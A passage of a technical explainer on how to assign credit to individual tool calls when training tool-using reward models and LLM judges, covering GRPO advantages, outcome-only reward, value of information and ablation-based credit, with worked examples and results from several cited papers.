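# Crediting individual tool calls when training reward models

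## How a reward model that calls tools is trained

A reward model, usually itself a language model, scores the output of another language model. Developers use the scores in reinforcement learning, where the model under training writes a response, the reward model grades it, and the training algorithm makes highly graded responses more likely. Some reward models now search the web, run code or query a table before they grade a response.

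When developers train a reward model that calls tools, they usually know only whether its final verdict matched a reference label. But the model may have made several tool calls before that verdict, and some may have helped while others wasted time or misled it. Outcome-only reward scores the whole run by its verdict, while call-level credit scores each call separately. Most experiments with call-level credit have trained agents that answer questions, so applying their results to reward models requires an inference. Existing tool-calling reward models have made fair progress without call-level credit.

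### Reward models, judges and tools

The standard reward model maps a prompt and a response to a single number. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the other one and $r_\theta$ for the model's score. The loss, as Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, give it, is

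$$\mathcal{L}_{RM} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The model outputs only a score for each response, without giving reasons. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference between the two scores to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other.

A generative judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, which can be a score, a preference such as "A is better", or a true-or-false judgment. Because the judge writes text, it can also write a request to a tool.

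A reward model often needs to call tools to judge a response correctly. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a poem of at least 350 words. A judge that only reads the poem asserts that it has 392 words and passes it, while a judge that runs one line of Python gets 321 and fails it. A careful enough reader could in principle count the words, but *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of evidence that careful reading cannot supply. These are the state of the world outside the text, such as whether a patch runs or a file really changed, and facts that the judge's weights do not hold, such as the current prescribing information for a drug. Human labellers face the same limits, and Li and colleagues note that labellers also use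 search engines and calculators when a comparison gets hard.

### One run, step by step

A run begins with the prompt and the responses under comparison. The judge writes some reasoning and then a call, meaning one tool request with its arguments. Software outside the model executes the call and appends the tool output to the text. The judge carries on from this longer text with more reasoning, another call, or the verdict. In the notation of Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), from an earlier version of the same paper, step $k$ of a run is

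$$(r_k, c_k) \sim J(x \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

where $J$ is the judge, $r_k$ its reasoning, $c_k$ the code it writes, $I$ the Python interpreter, $o_k$ the tool output and $s_k$ the text so far; $\oplus$ means "append". The judge produces only $r_k$ and $c_k$. The tokens of $o_k$ come from the tool, and Xu and colleagues leave them out of the training loss, because otherwise the judge might memorise outputs.

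In an invented example of the credit problem, a judge compares two short biographies of the same person, written to a word limit. They differ only in the birth year, which is right in biography A and wrong in biography B, so the correct verdict is A. The judge makes three tool calls before it decides.

| Point in the run | Tool output | Probability of verdict A |
|---|---|---|
| Before any call | none | 0.50 |
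| After call 1, a search for the birth year | a page with the year, which matches A | 0.85 |
| After call 2, the same search in other words | the same page | 0.86 |
| After call 3, a word count | both biographies within the limit | 0.80 |

The last column is the probability that the judge would give to verdict A if it had to stop at that point. The search for the year accounts for nearly all of the increase, and the reworded search added almost nothing. The word count is harder to credit. It lowers the probability of the correct verdict here because it rules out one way B might have lost, but a judge that never checks the user's word limit will eventually pass a text that breaks it.

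### Outcome-only reward and GRPO

Under outcome-only reward the run above earns $R = 1$ if the verdict is A and $R = 0$ if it is B. To turn that into a training update, developers commonly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ runs on the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. The advantage, which says how much better a run did than the baseline, is

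$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The index $i$ identifies a run and $t$ a token within it. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$, so every token that the judge wrote in run $i$ receives the same advantage, whether it is in a good call, a useless call or the verdict.

The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. For each token the algorithm maximises

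$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\big)$$

usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and the clipping keeps any single update small. This ratio does vary from token to token. But it tracks how far the model has already moved on that token, which has nothing to do with how useful the token was.

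In a group of eight runs on the biographies, six might end with verdict A, which is correct, and two with verdict B. The mean reward is then 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct run gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong run about −1.73. If the three-call run is one of the six, the search for the birth year, the reworded search and the word count all get +0.58. But after these calls the judge gives verdict A a probability of 0.80, so it will draw verdict B one time in five. If the run is one of the two wrong ones, the search that found the right year gets −1.73, which is three times as large as the advantage it would have got with verdict A, and in the opposite direction.

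Averaging over many groups reduces this problem. Runs that search for the year end in verdict A more often than runs that do not, so training reinforces the search on average. The reworded search hardly changes the odds of a correct verdict, so training neither consistently reinforces nor discourages it, and whether the model keeps doing it is mostly a matter of chance. When all eight runs in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that group. Xu and colleagues filter out such prompts.

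### From imitated calls to reinforced ones

Themis, the first tool-calling reward model, learned its calls by imitation, so it did not face this problem. It writes a thought and a call, receives the tool output, writes a rationale and then produces a numerical score. Li and colleagues generated examples of this process with three copies of GPT-4. One wrote plausible wrong answers, another decided which tool to call, and the third wrote the rationale, while people ran the tools. This produced 13,604 training examples covering seven tools. Themis was trained on the ranking loss given earlier plus a next-token loss on the traces, so each call in a trace served as its own target. Li and colleagues removed traces with format errors, failed executions, no relevant call or more than three steps. None of these filters measured how much a call changed the judgment, and a model that imitates traces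 will also copy their redundant calls.

Imitation still worked well overall. A 7-billion-parameter Themis trained on all the tools together ranked 93.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 75.6% for an ordinary reward model built on the same base model. Accuracy rose most where the answers needed translation, from 33.7% to 90.9%. With Google search, though, it fell from 72.4% to 64.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the mixed sources of the data.

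Reinforcement learning came in with TIR-Judge, the system that Xu and colleagues describe. They present it as the first to train a judge's reasoning and tool use jointly by reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge has one tool, a Python interpreter, and learned from about 26,000 preference examples with a variant of GRPO and eight runs per prompt. Its reward for a run is

$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9\,\mathbb{I}[R_t = 1 \wedge R_f = 1]\big)$$

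The correctness term $R_c$ is 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 otherwise. The format term $R_f$ is 1 if the output follows the required layout; on safety and general-helpfulness prompts, the judge must also make no tool calls. The tool term $R_t$ is 1 only if all the code runs without error and the judge makes no more than three calls. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The reward for a run is therefore 1, 0.1 or 0, and the later version of the paper lists those three cases.

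This is an outcome-only reward with conditions attached. The tool term depends on the calls but not on whether they helped, and it gives one value for the whole run. A single syntax error cuts the reward for a correct run from 1 to 0.1, and the lower reward applies to every token, including those in the good calls. A judge with a search tool would receive the full 1 for the three-call run on the biographies, even though one call was a reworded search, because all three calls are free of syntax errors and within the budget.

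Xu and colleagues trained two versions. TIR-Judge-Distill started from about 10,000 runs by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which reached the right verdict. TIR-Judge-Zero had no teacher and alternated reinforcement learning with rounds of fine-tuning on its own successful runs. The averages below are for choosing the better of two responses on PPE Correctness, a judge benchmark that covers knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following.

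| Judge | 4B base model | 8B base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, text only | 60.4 | 65.5 |
| Base model with Python, no further training | 60.8 | 65.7 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | 76.3 | 75.7 |

Access to Python made almost no difference until the judge had trained with it. When judges scored responses one at a time, access without training lowered the 8B base model's score from 61.1 to 56.7. Across the benchmarks, Xu and colleagues report gains of up to 6.4% for single scores and 7.7% for pairs over text-only reasoning judges. In picking the best of several responses on RewardBench 2, the 8B TIR-Judge-Zero averaged 73.4, compared with 76.5 for Claude Opus 4, a far larger model that then led the leaderboard. Xu and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning on the same data with code execution switched off. The judges with the tool did better on reasoning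 and instruction following, while the text-only judges did slightly better on chat and safety.

The result for TIR-Judge-Zero matters most for the question of credit. Without a teacher or a score for any single call, the judge learned to use its tool well enough to gain ten points or more over its base model. The fine-tuning rounds did discourage unnecessary calls to some extent, because Xu and colleagues kept one correct run for each prompt and preferred the one with the fewest calls. This would weed out the reworded search. But under the same rule, a run that guessed A without making a call would beat the run that looked up the year, and half of such guesses are correct on a prompt where the judge starts at 0.50.

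### How many calls there are to credit

Dividing credit among tool calls matters more when there are many of them. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier to check solutions to mathematics problems. The verifier works through each solution twice, forwards from the premises and backwards from the conclusion, and can run Python along the way. It was first fine-tuned on 15,000 synthetic samples whose verdicts were correct, then trained with GRPO on 50,000 more. The GRPO reward depended only on the outcome, with +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

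With a cap of three calls per sample, the trained verifier averaged 1.60 calls when its verdict was correct and 1.34 when it was wrong. The median was 1 for correct verdicts and 0 for wrong ones. At least half of the wrong verdicts therefore came from samples with no calls, so call-level credit could not be assigned in those samples. If a tool could have prevented the error, the verifier's mistake was deciding not to use one.

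When a run contains only one tool call, there is no need to divide credit among calls. But the call may have made a difference, or the verdict may have been right anyway, and a reward based only on the outcome is the same in both cases. The credit problem therefore remains, though it is smaller than for agents that make dozens of searches for one answer.

The averages may also hide a split between samples with no calls and samples with several. If at least half of the samples with wrong verdicts made no call, an average of 1.34 means the others averaged about 2.7 or more, close to the cap. This assumes that the count excludes requests blocked by the cap, which made up about 2% of the total. Multi-call runs would then be a minority of the data, and call-level credit would have most of its effect on those runs.

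The gap between 1.60 and 1.34 doesn't prove that calls help, because problems that suit a quick computation may simply be easier to judge. Removing Python altogether is a better test, and it shows a modest effect. Zhang and colleagues had the verifier pick the best of 128 candidate solutions on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Accuracy was 72.4% for the base model, 77.4% for the verifier without Python and 79.0% with it. With 64 candidates, Python added only 0.2 points. Most of the improvement on these problems came from the structured checking, and even perfect credit for calls could have added little.

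### Whether good calls can come from outcomes alone

Accuracy is an indirect measure of how well a judge picks its calls. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the calls themselves in *VeriCUA*, a reward model for agents that operate a computer through its screen. After an agent finishes a task, a trainable Judge reads the task, the action log and the last screenshots. It can then give a verdict or send a list of unresolved checks to a separate model, the Probe, which inspects the live computer and reports back. Here, a request to the Probe is a call and the returned evidence is the tool output. The Probe's weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from the Judge's requests.

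Wang and colleagues examined 33 cases in which the decisive evidence was missing from the recording but still reachable on the machine. With the trained 4-billion-parameter Judge, 61.9% of the Probe's actions were aimed at evidence relevant to the task, and 5.5% were aimless scrolling or waiting. With a prompted GPT-5.4 as the Judge and the same Probe, the figures were 47.6% and 16.2%. In one case, the task was to disable a presentation setting. The trained Judge's request specified the setting's menu, and the Probe confirmed the setting in two steps. GPT-5.4's request omitted the location, and the Probe stopped without confirming it after nine steps.

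The Judge was not rewarded for individual checks. A correct verdict earned it +1.0 without probing and +0.7 with probing, a wrong verdict earned −0.7 without probing and −0.3 with probing, and failing to reach a valid verdict earned −1.0. The reward depends on whether the Judge used the Probe, not on how often or how well, so one well-aimed request earns as much as two clumsy ones for the same verdict. Wang and colleagues could not use GRPO, because a computer's state at the end of a task is hard to recreate and each state allows only one attempt. They instead used REINFORCE++ and compared each run with the other runs in its batch. Like the reward, the resulting advantage is a single number for the whole run, applied to every token the Judge wrote. Wang and colleagues write that training credits each check by the evidence it yields, but it does so only indirectly, through the final verdict.

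At 50% confidence, a Judge's expected reward is 0.15 if it answers at once and 0.20 if it first makes a probe that yields no information. Below about 57% confidence, even a useless probe gives a higher expected reward than no probe, so the schedule partly rewards tool use itself. A useful probe raises the expected reward much more. On the biographies, a search that lifts the probability of the right verdict to 0.85 would raise the expected reward to 0.55.

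VeriCUA does not show that call-level credit is unnecessary, because its Judge, a small model, may have learned to aim its checks well before reinforcement learning rewarded it for little more than its verdicts. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the Judge on about 1,270 runs by a larger model, Kimi K2.6, keeping runs whose final verdicts were right. On OSWorld, the desktop benchmark used for training, the Judge's agreement with the true outcomes rose from 73.7% to 79.4% after fine-tuning and to 82.0% after reinforcement learning, so more than two thirds of the gain came before the outcome reward was used. Wang and colleagues report no probe figures for the fine-tuned Judge alone, and they compare the trained small model with a different, prompted one. The better aim may therefore come from the teacher's examples, from the reward, or from both.

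Even so, neither stage scored individual checks, because the filter on the teacher's runs used only the final verdict. So fairly good calls do not require call-level credit, at least when a capable teacher supplies the examples. The calls could still be better, though. Under the trained Judge, 21.7% of the Probe's actions hit dead ends (compared with 25.4% under GPT-5.4), and 13.6% returned to something the Probe had already inspected.

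## What it means to credit a single call

The credit given to a tool call might reflect either how good an idea the call was or what it returned. These can conflict, because a sensible search may return nothing and a poor one may happen to return the answer. Reinforcement learning usually starts with the advantage, which compares the results of an action with the average result from the same point.

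### The value of a state and of a call

Write $s$ for the text of a run so far, including the prompt, the responses and any earlier calls and tool outputs. The return is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected return is the probability of a correct verdict. For a call $c$ made at $s$,

$$V(s) = P(\text{correct}\mid s),\qquad Q(s,c) = P(\text{correct}\mid s,c),\qquad A(s,c) = Q(s,c)-V(s)$$

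The state value $V$ averages over everything the judge might do next, including giving its verdict at once. The action value $Q$ fixes the next call and averages over the outputs the tool might return. In both cases, the judge then continues as usual. The advantage of the call is the difference $A = Q - V$.

In a simplified version of the biography example, the judge can either guess without searching, which is right half the time, or search once for the birth year and then give its verdict. The search finds the right page 80% of the time, and the verdict is then right with probability 0.85. Otherwise, the judge has to guess. The action value of the search is therefore 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.78. If the judge searches in half of its runs, the state value at the start is 0.64, halfway between 0.78 and 0.50. Subtracting this from each action value gives an advantage of +0.14 for searching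 and −0.14 for guessing.

The state value of 0.64 is higher than the 0.50 that the judge would score if it had to stop, because it includes searches that the judge may still make. It therefore also depends on how often the judge searches. If the judge starts searching in nine runs out of ten, the state value rises to about 0.75 and the advantage of the search falls to about 0.03, even though the search works as well as before. A small advantage can therefore mean either that a call is useless or that it is useful and the judge nearly always makes it.

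The action value also averages over good and bad luck with the tool. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, separate the two by treating the environment as a second agent with an advantage of its own. Without discounting, and with a reward only at the end, their decomposition of a run is

$$R = V(s_0) + \sum_k \big[A(s_{k-1},c_k) + B_k\big],\qquad B_k = V(s_k)-Q(s_{k-1},c_k)$$

Here $A$ is the effect of the judge's action (skill) and $B$ is the effect of the output it gets back (luck). The verdict counts as the last action and has no luck term. Pan and Schölkopf tested the idea on small video games, but the algebra also applies to tool calls.

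For a run that finds the page and ends in the correct verdict, the total of 1 is made up of 0.64 from the starting value, 0.14 from the decision to search, 0.07 from the luck of finding the page and 0.15 from the verdict. If the same run ends in the wrong verdict, only the last term changes, to −0.85, which brings the total to 0, and the decision to search is still credited with +0.14.

The action value alone would make a poor reward for each step. In the original run, the reworded search has an action value of about 0.86, nearly all of it due to the search before it. A judge rewarded by action value could therefore receive that amount again by repeating itself, even though the advantage of the repeat is close to zero. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove more generally that if the step rewards are the advantages of any fixed policy, the policy that maximises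 their sum also maximises the true return. They also show that training with action values as step rewards can end in a worse policy.

### Four things that can go right or wrong

The judge decides to call a tool, writes the arguments, gets an output and then uses it. Each step can succeed or fail separately and requires a different comparison.

| What the score is about | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Decision to call | the calls the judge might write here, on average, against answering without a call |
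| Arguments | this call against the other calls the judge might write here |
| Output | this output against the average output of the same call |
| Use of the output | the judge's verdict against what a competent reader would conclude from the same text |

The advantage of a call combines the decision and the arguments. If the judge makes some call at $s$ with probability $p$, and $\bar Q(s)$ is the average action value of the calls it might write, then

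$$A(s,c) = \big[Q(s,c)-\bar Q(s)\big] + (1-p)\big[\bar Q(s)-Q(s,\text{stop})\big]$$

The first bracket scores the arguments, and the second scores the decision to call the tool. The tool's output affects only Pan and Schölkopf's luck term. No separate term measures how well the judge uses the output, because $V$ and $Q$ are both defined for a judge whose skill at this is fixed.

In the biography example, a sensible search that returns nothing still has an advantage of +0.14, but the luck term is −0.28, so the state value falls from 0.64 to 0.50. Scoring the search by its result would discourage a call that the judge should make again.

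A badly worded query that finds the page one time in five has an action value of 0.57 and an advantage of −0.07. When it does find the page, the luck term is +0.28, so the total change is +0.21. A well-worded query that finds the page has the same total, with an advantage of +0.14 and a luck term of +0.07. A score based only on the states before the call and after the output can't distinguish the well-worded query from the lucky one.

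If a judge ignores a correct search result and guesses, the search has the same action value as guessing without it, so its advantage is zero even though nothing was wrong with the call. Training on that advantage doesn't encourage the judge to search, and a judge that doesn't search gets no practice at reading results. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in a model that answers questions. Llama 3.2 3B called a calculator on 97% of a set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers and scored 0.02 out of 1. When the researchers allowed calls on only 20% of the problems, it scored 0.14. A calculator's arithmetic is exact, so the extra errors must have come from the expressions the model wrote or from how it used the results.

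Models can also rely too much on a tool's output. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions about images. In 309 sampled calls, the tool was wrong but the agent's answer before the call was right. After 13.9% of those calls, the agent's answer was wrong. This figure is rough because two rounds of automatic annotation disagreed on 35% of the sample.

The last hard case is a check that confirms the judge's existing verdict. Suppose the judge gives a verdict with 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time at that confidence. A perfectly reliable check will confirm the verdict in nine runs out of ten and overturn it in the tenth, which raises accuracy from 0.90 to 1.00. A score that counts changed verdicts gives the check no credit in the nine runs where it confirms the verdict. But the wrong verdict can't be identified before checking, so the decision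 to check raises expected accuracy by 0.10 in every run.

Of these four things, the need for a call seems the easiest to measure. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, had six language models attempt tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. A simple linear classifier predicted this label from the model's internal activations before it answered. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier ranked the one that needed a tool higher 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues could also predict need, but could not reliably predict whether a call would help, which depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. Neither group studied reward models. If the pattern carries over, it should be easier to score a judge's decision to call a tool than the particular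 call it made.

### Calls that only make sense together

The advantage scores calls one at a time, in the order the judge made them. This is a problem when the value of one call depends on another. In the biography run, the first search raised the probability of the correct verdict from 0.50 to 0.85, and the reworded search raised it to 0.86. Suppose the reworded search would also have reached 0.85 on its own. Scored in order, the first search gets 0.35 and the reworded search gets 0.01. But removing either search while keeping the other lowers the probability by only 0.01, which would suggest that neither search mattered.

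Two calls can also be useful only in combination. For example, response A gives Thursday as the day a parcel arrived, and response B gives Friday. One table query returns the day of dispatch, Tuesday, and another returns the time in transit, two days. If the judge starts with neither fact, either result alone leaves the probability of a correct verdict at 0.50. With both, the judge can work out that the parcel arrived on Thursday, and the probability rises to, say, 0.95.

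| Pair of calls | Gain from both | Credit in order | Loss if one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two searches for the birth year | 0.36 | 0.35, then 0.01 | 0.01 for either |
| Dispatch day and transit time | 0.45 | 0.00, then 0.45 | 0.45 for either |

Removing calls one at a time gives the two searches far too little total credit and gives the two table queries twice what they gained together. Scoring calls in order always gives the right total, but the split depends on which call came first. Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each call's contribution over every possible order, would give 0.18 to each search and about 0.23 to each table query. These are fair shares of the gain, but they don't show that the judge could drop one of the searches with almost no loss of accuracy, while it needs both queries. To see that, a developer needs the accuracy for each pair with neither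 call, with each call alone and with both, which is more than one number per call can record.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, computed both effects exactly for planning problems in which an agent has to ask for missing facts. They score a fact by the loss, from 0 to 1, that even the safest plan risks when the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds. In one task, the fact that vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00 scored 0.353 for a planner who knew only the written records, but 0.007 for a planner who already knew every other missing fact. A 25-minute limit on each ride scored 0 for the first planner and 0.141 for the second. A return time for vehicle 2 scored 0 for both, because the same plan was best whether or not it held. These scores measure worst-case loss instead of average accuracy, but they also show that a fact's value depends on what else the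 planner knows.

The state value credits the dispatch query in the parcel example better than the table suggests, because it accounts for the queries likely to follow. If the judge goes on to query the transit time in, say, 80% of runs, the state value after the dispatch query is already 0.86. If the judge never makes the second query, the state value stays at 0.50 and the dispatch query gets no credit. So training does little to reinforce the first query in a judge that hasn't yet learned to combine the two.

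The advantage does not measure how necessary a call was. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the field has no agreed definition of credit, and argues that credit should reflect how necessary an action was as well as whether it was optimal. By that standard, the search that found the birth year contributed 0.35 but was not necessary, since the reworded search would have found it too.

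### Do the errors of outcome-only reward average out?

The argument for call-level credit has four steps.

1. Calls in the same run differ in how much they help.
2. Outcome-only reward gives all of them the same advantage.
3. So useless calls get positive credit in runs that end well, and useful calls get negative credit in runs that end badly.
4. These errors make training slower, or the trained judge worse, than if each call had its own credit.

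The first three steps are hard to dispute. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) and *TACO* (2026), which both train agents instead of reward models, start from the same observation. The disagreement is about the fourth step, because errors in single runs may cancel out over many runs.

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the reward of the run, usually after subtracting a baseline $b$. If $\pi(c\mid s)$ is the probability that the judge writes call $c$ at $s$, then for any baseline that doesn't depend on the call,

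$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(c\mid s)\,\big|\,s\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,c)\,\nabla\log\pi(c\mid s)\,\big|\,s\big]$$

On average, outcome-only reward already credits each call with its advantage. This is because runs that make call $c$ at $s$ have an average reward of $Q(s,c)$, and because the gradient term averages to zero, so changing the baseline does not change the average gradient. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) describe the objective as a whole, saying that REINFORCE performs gradient ascent on the probability of a correct answer, averaged over prompts.

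*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes the same argument about chains of reasoning. If correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, its expected advantage is positive, even though some correct reasoning ends in a wrong answer. The formula multiplies the gap between the two success rates by the share of runs that don't yet reason correctly, so it has the same form as the term for the decision to call. The paper studies models that answer questions, but the same logic would apply to a judge whose verdicts are more often right when it searches.

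The remaining problem is variance. In the simplified biography example, with a baseline of 0.64, the search gets +0.36 in the 78% of runs that end well and −0.64 in the rest. The average is +0.14, which is the search's advantage, but the standard deviation is about 0.41. It takes about 35 runs with that search for the standard error to fall to half the advantage. If the advantage were 0.01 with the same standard deviation, it would take about 6,900. A judge hardly ever writes the same call after exactly the same text, so in practice training has to average across similar calls on different prompts.

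GRPO changes this reply in two ways. First, it includes each run's own reward in the group mean. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that this multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the number of runs per prompt. With eight runs, the gradient is an eighth too short but points the same way. Second, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which has a larger effect. Davis and Recht show that with 0-or-1 rewards and large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, where $p$ is the accuracy on a prompt. This scales each prompt's gradient in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 when the judge is guessing between two responses and about 4.6 when it is right 95% of the time. A one-point gain in accuracy counts more than twice as much on the easy prompt as on the one where the judge is guessing. Davis and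 Recht see no reason to prefer this weighting to plain accuracy.

Within one prompt, the expected credit of every call is multiplied by the same positive number, so useful calls still get more credit on average than useless ones. GRPO is biased for average verdict accuracy, but its errors on individual calls still average out. Other details of the update can interfere, such as clipping or token averaging that gives long runs more weight. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* links this weighting to negative net credit for tool calls in agents.

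Jia and colleagues offer a more theoretical reason to doubt that step-by-step rewards are needed. They show that a learner with a fixed set of runs and only their total rewards can estimate rewards for the individual steps, then train on those estimates. It does about as well as a learner that saw the step rewards from the start, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. But their error bound grows with the number of steps to the power 1.5, so, other things equal, runs ten times as long need 1,000 times as much data for the same guarantee. The result also assumes that the data cover the situations the trained model will meet, which is demanding when the state is the whole text so far. The theorem concerns how much information the total rewards contain, and GRPO may not use that information efficiently.

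So the fourth step of the argument holds only in a weaker form. Call-level credit should help when it has much less variance than the final verdict and its own errors don't push training in the wrong direction. Those errors may not average out over more runs. For example, a score that always gives zero to checks that confirm a verdict will make the same error in every run.

### What a call is worth and what it costs

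Decision theory has an older measure of a call's worth, the value of information, which Liu and colleagues trace to Howard's 1966 work. For a tool call, it is the probability of a correct answer if the tool runs, minus the probability if the model skips the call. In the simplified biography example, this is 0.78 − 0.50 = 0.28. The search's advantage was only 0.14 because advantage compares the search with the judge's average behaviour, which already includes searching half the time. Unlike the advantage, the value of information in this example doesn't shrink as the judge searches more often.

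Calls also take time and money. If a developer is willing to give up $\lambda$ of accuracy to save one call, a call is worth making when its value of information exceeds $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the first search for the birth year (0.28) and the check by a judge that was 90% sure (0.10) are worth making, but the reworded search (0.01) is not. In training, the developer can subtract $\lambda$ from the return for every call and keep the same definitions of $V$, $Q$ and $A$. Useless calls then have a negative advantage instead of an advantage of zero. The right $\lambda$ depends on the application and cannot be learned from data on verdicts. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison to decide when an agent should ask its user a question, weighing the question's value of information against the burden on the user.

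Discouraging all tool calls is a poor substitute for judging the value of each one. When Sun and colleagues told Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive and that it should use them sparingly, it cut useful calls along with useless ones. Accuracy fell by 17.3 points on easy tasks and 42.4 points on hard ones for each call per task that the model cut.

In theory, extra information can't lower the expected accuracy of an ideal reasoner, who could always ignore it, but real models fall short of this ideal. Liu and colleagues asked their image agent for its best answer just before and just after each of 15,782 calls. The answer went from wrong to right in 11.8% of cases, went from right to wrong in 9.9%, and stayed right or stayed wrong in the other 78.3%. Some calls in this last group may still have helped by confirming a correct answer or supplying part of the evidence for a later one.

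The true value of information also can't be measured from a single run, because the model either makes the call or skips it, and we see only one outcome. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small controller on a stand-in that counted a call as worth making only if it turned a wrong answer into a right one and the run ended correctly. This rule would give no credit to the confirming check or to the first parcel query. Even so, the controller reduced calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question with little change in average accuracy, so most of the calls it blocked were unnecessary for these agents.

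## Credit from removing or replacing a tool's output

One way to find out what a tool output was worth is to take it away and see how much worse the verdict gets. Ablation credit is the resulting drop in verdict accuracy. Write $s_K$ for the text of a run just before the verdict, and $\tilde s_K^{(k)}$ for the same text after a developer has removed or replaced the output of call $k$. The credit for that call is

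$$C_k = P(\text{correct}\mid s_K) - P(\text{correct}\mid \tilde s_K^{(k)})$$

The formula does not specify what to do with the text the judge wrote after the output. All of that text may depend on the output, so a developer has to decide whether to keep it, discard it or have the judge write it again.

| Version | What the credit measures | Extra generation per call |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the output, keep the rest of the run | how much the verdict relies on the output itself, given all the later text | one verdict |
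| Replace the output, keep the rest of the run | the same, compared with an empty, random or false result | one verdict |
| Stop before the call and force a verdict | everything that happened from the call onwards | one verdict |
| Remove or replace, then resample the rest | how much worse the judge does when it carries on without this output or this call | the rest of the run, several times |

A verdict such as "A" is only a few tokens long, so the first three versions add little generation, though the model has to process the text again. Resampling takes far more compute. Suppose a run with three calls contains four equal stretches of the judge's own text, one before each call and one before the verdict. Resampling once after each output regenerates three stretches, then two, then one, or one and a half runs in total. With four continuations per output, each original run adds the equivalent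 of six more, so a group of eight runs grows to the equivalent of 56. The tools also have to run again.

The credit a call receives also depends on what replaces its output. "No results found" is usually safer than a plain deletion, because the judge has seen empty results before but never a call with nothing after it. A random output, such as a page about someone else, shows whether the content mattered or only the presence of a result. If the replacement is a false page that gives the birth year in biography B, the probability of verdict A might fall from 0.85 to 0.10. That drop of 0.75 is more than twice the 0.35 that the true page contributed, because it includes the harm done by the false page. A judge that accepts every page as true would show the largest drops, so false outputs are a good test of whether a judge reads its results but a poor basis for a training reward.

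### Redundant searches and quoted results

The biography run from the first section ended with a probability of 0.80 for the correct verdict, A. Deleting outputs from the finished run might give these figures:

| Outputs deleted | Probability of verdict A | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | |
| first search | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| reworded search | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| both searches | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| word count | 0.86 | −0.06 |

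Because the two searches are redundant, their separate credits are 0.01 and 0.00, although the pair is worth 0.30. If the developer also subtracts 0.02 per call, both searches get negative credit, and training could teach the judge to skip them both and lose its only evidence.

Deleting outputs in groups reveals the 0.30, but the number of possible groups grows quickly, from 7 for three calls to 1,023 for ten. Grouping only outputs with the same content takes less computation, and these are easy to identify when two searches return the same web address. The developer still has to divide the 0.30 between the searches.

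The table also assumes that the judge wrote nothing about the page. In practice, it would probably add a sentence after the first search, such as "the page confirms the year in biography A". If the developer deletes both outputs, that sentence stays, and the probability might fall only from 0.80 to 0.78 because the judge can get the answer from its own notes. The two searches together then get only 0.02 of credit, even though the verdict depends on what they found.

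This kind of credit partly measures how much of the tool's output the judge left out of its later text. Two judges could make the same search and reach the same verdict, and the one that recorded its evidence more clearly would get less credit. Training on such a score would discourage the judge from explaining its verdicts. A developer could also delete the quotations, but a sentence like "A is more accurate" would still reflect what the search found. It is safer to discard everything after the output and then either force a verdict or resample.

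### Forcing a verdict before the call

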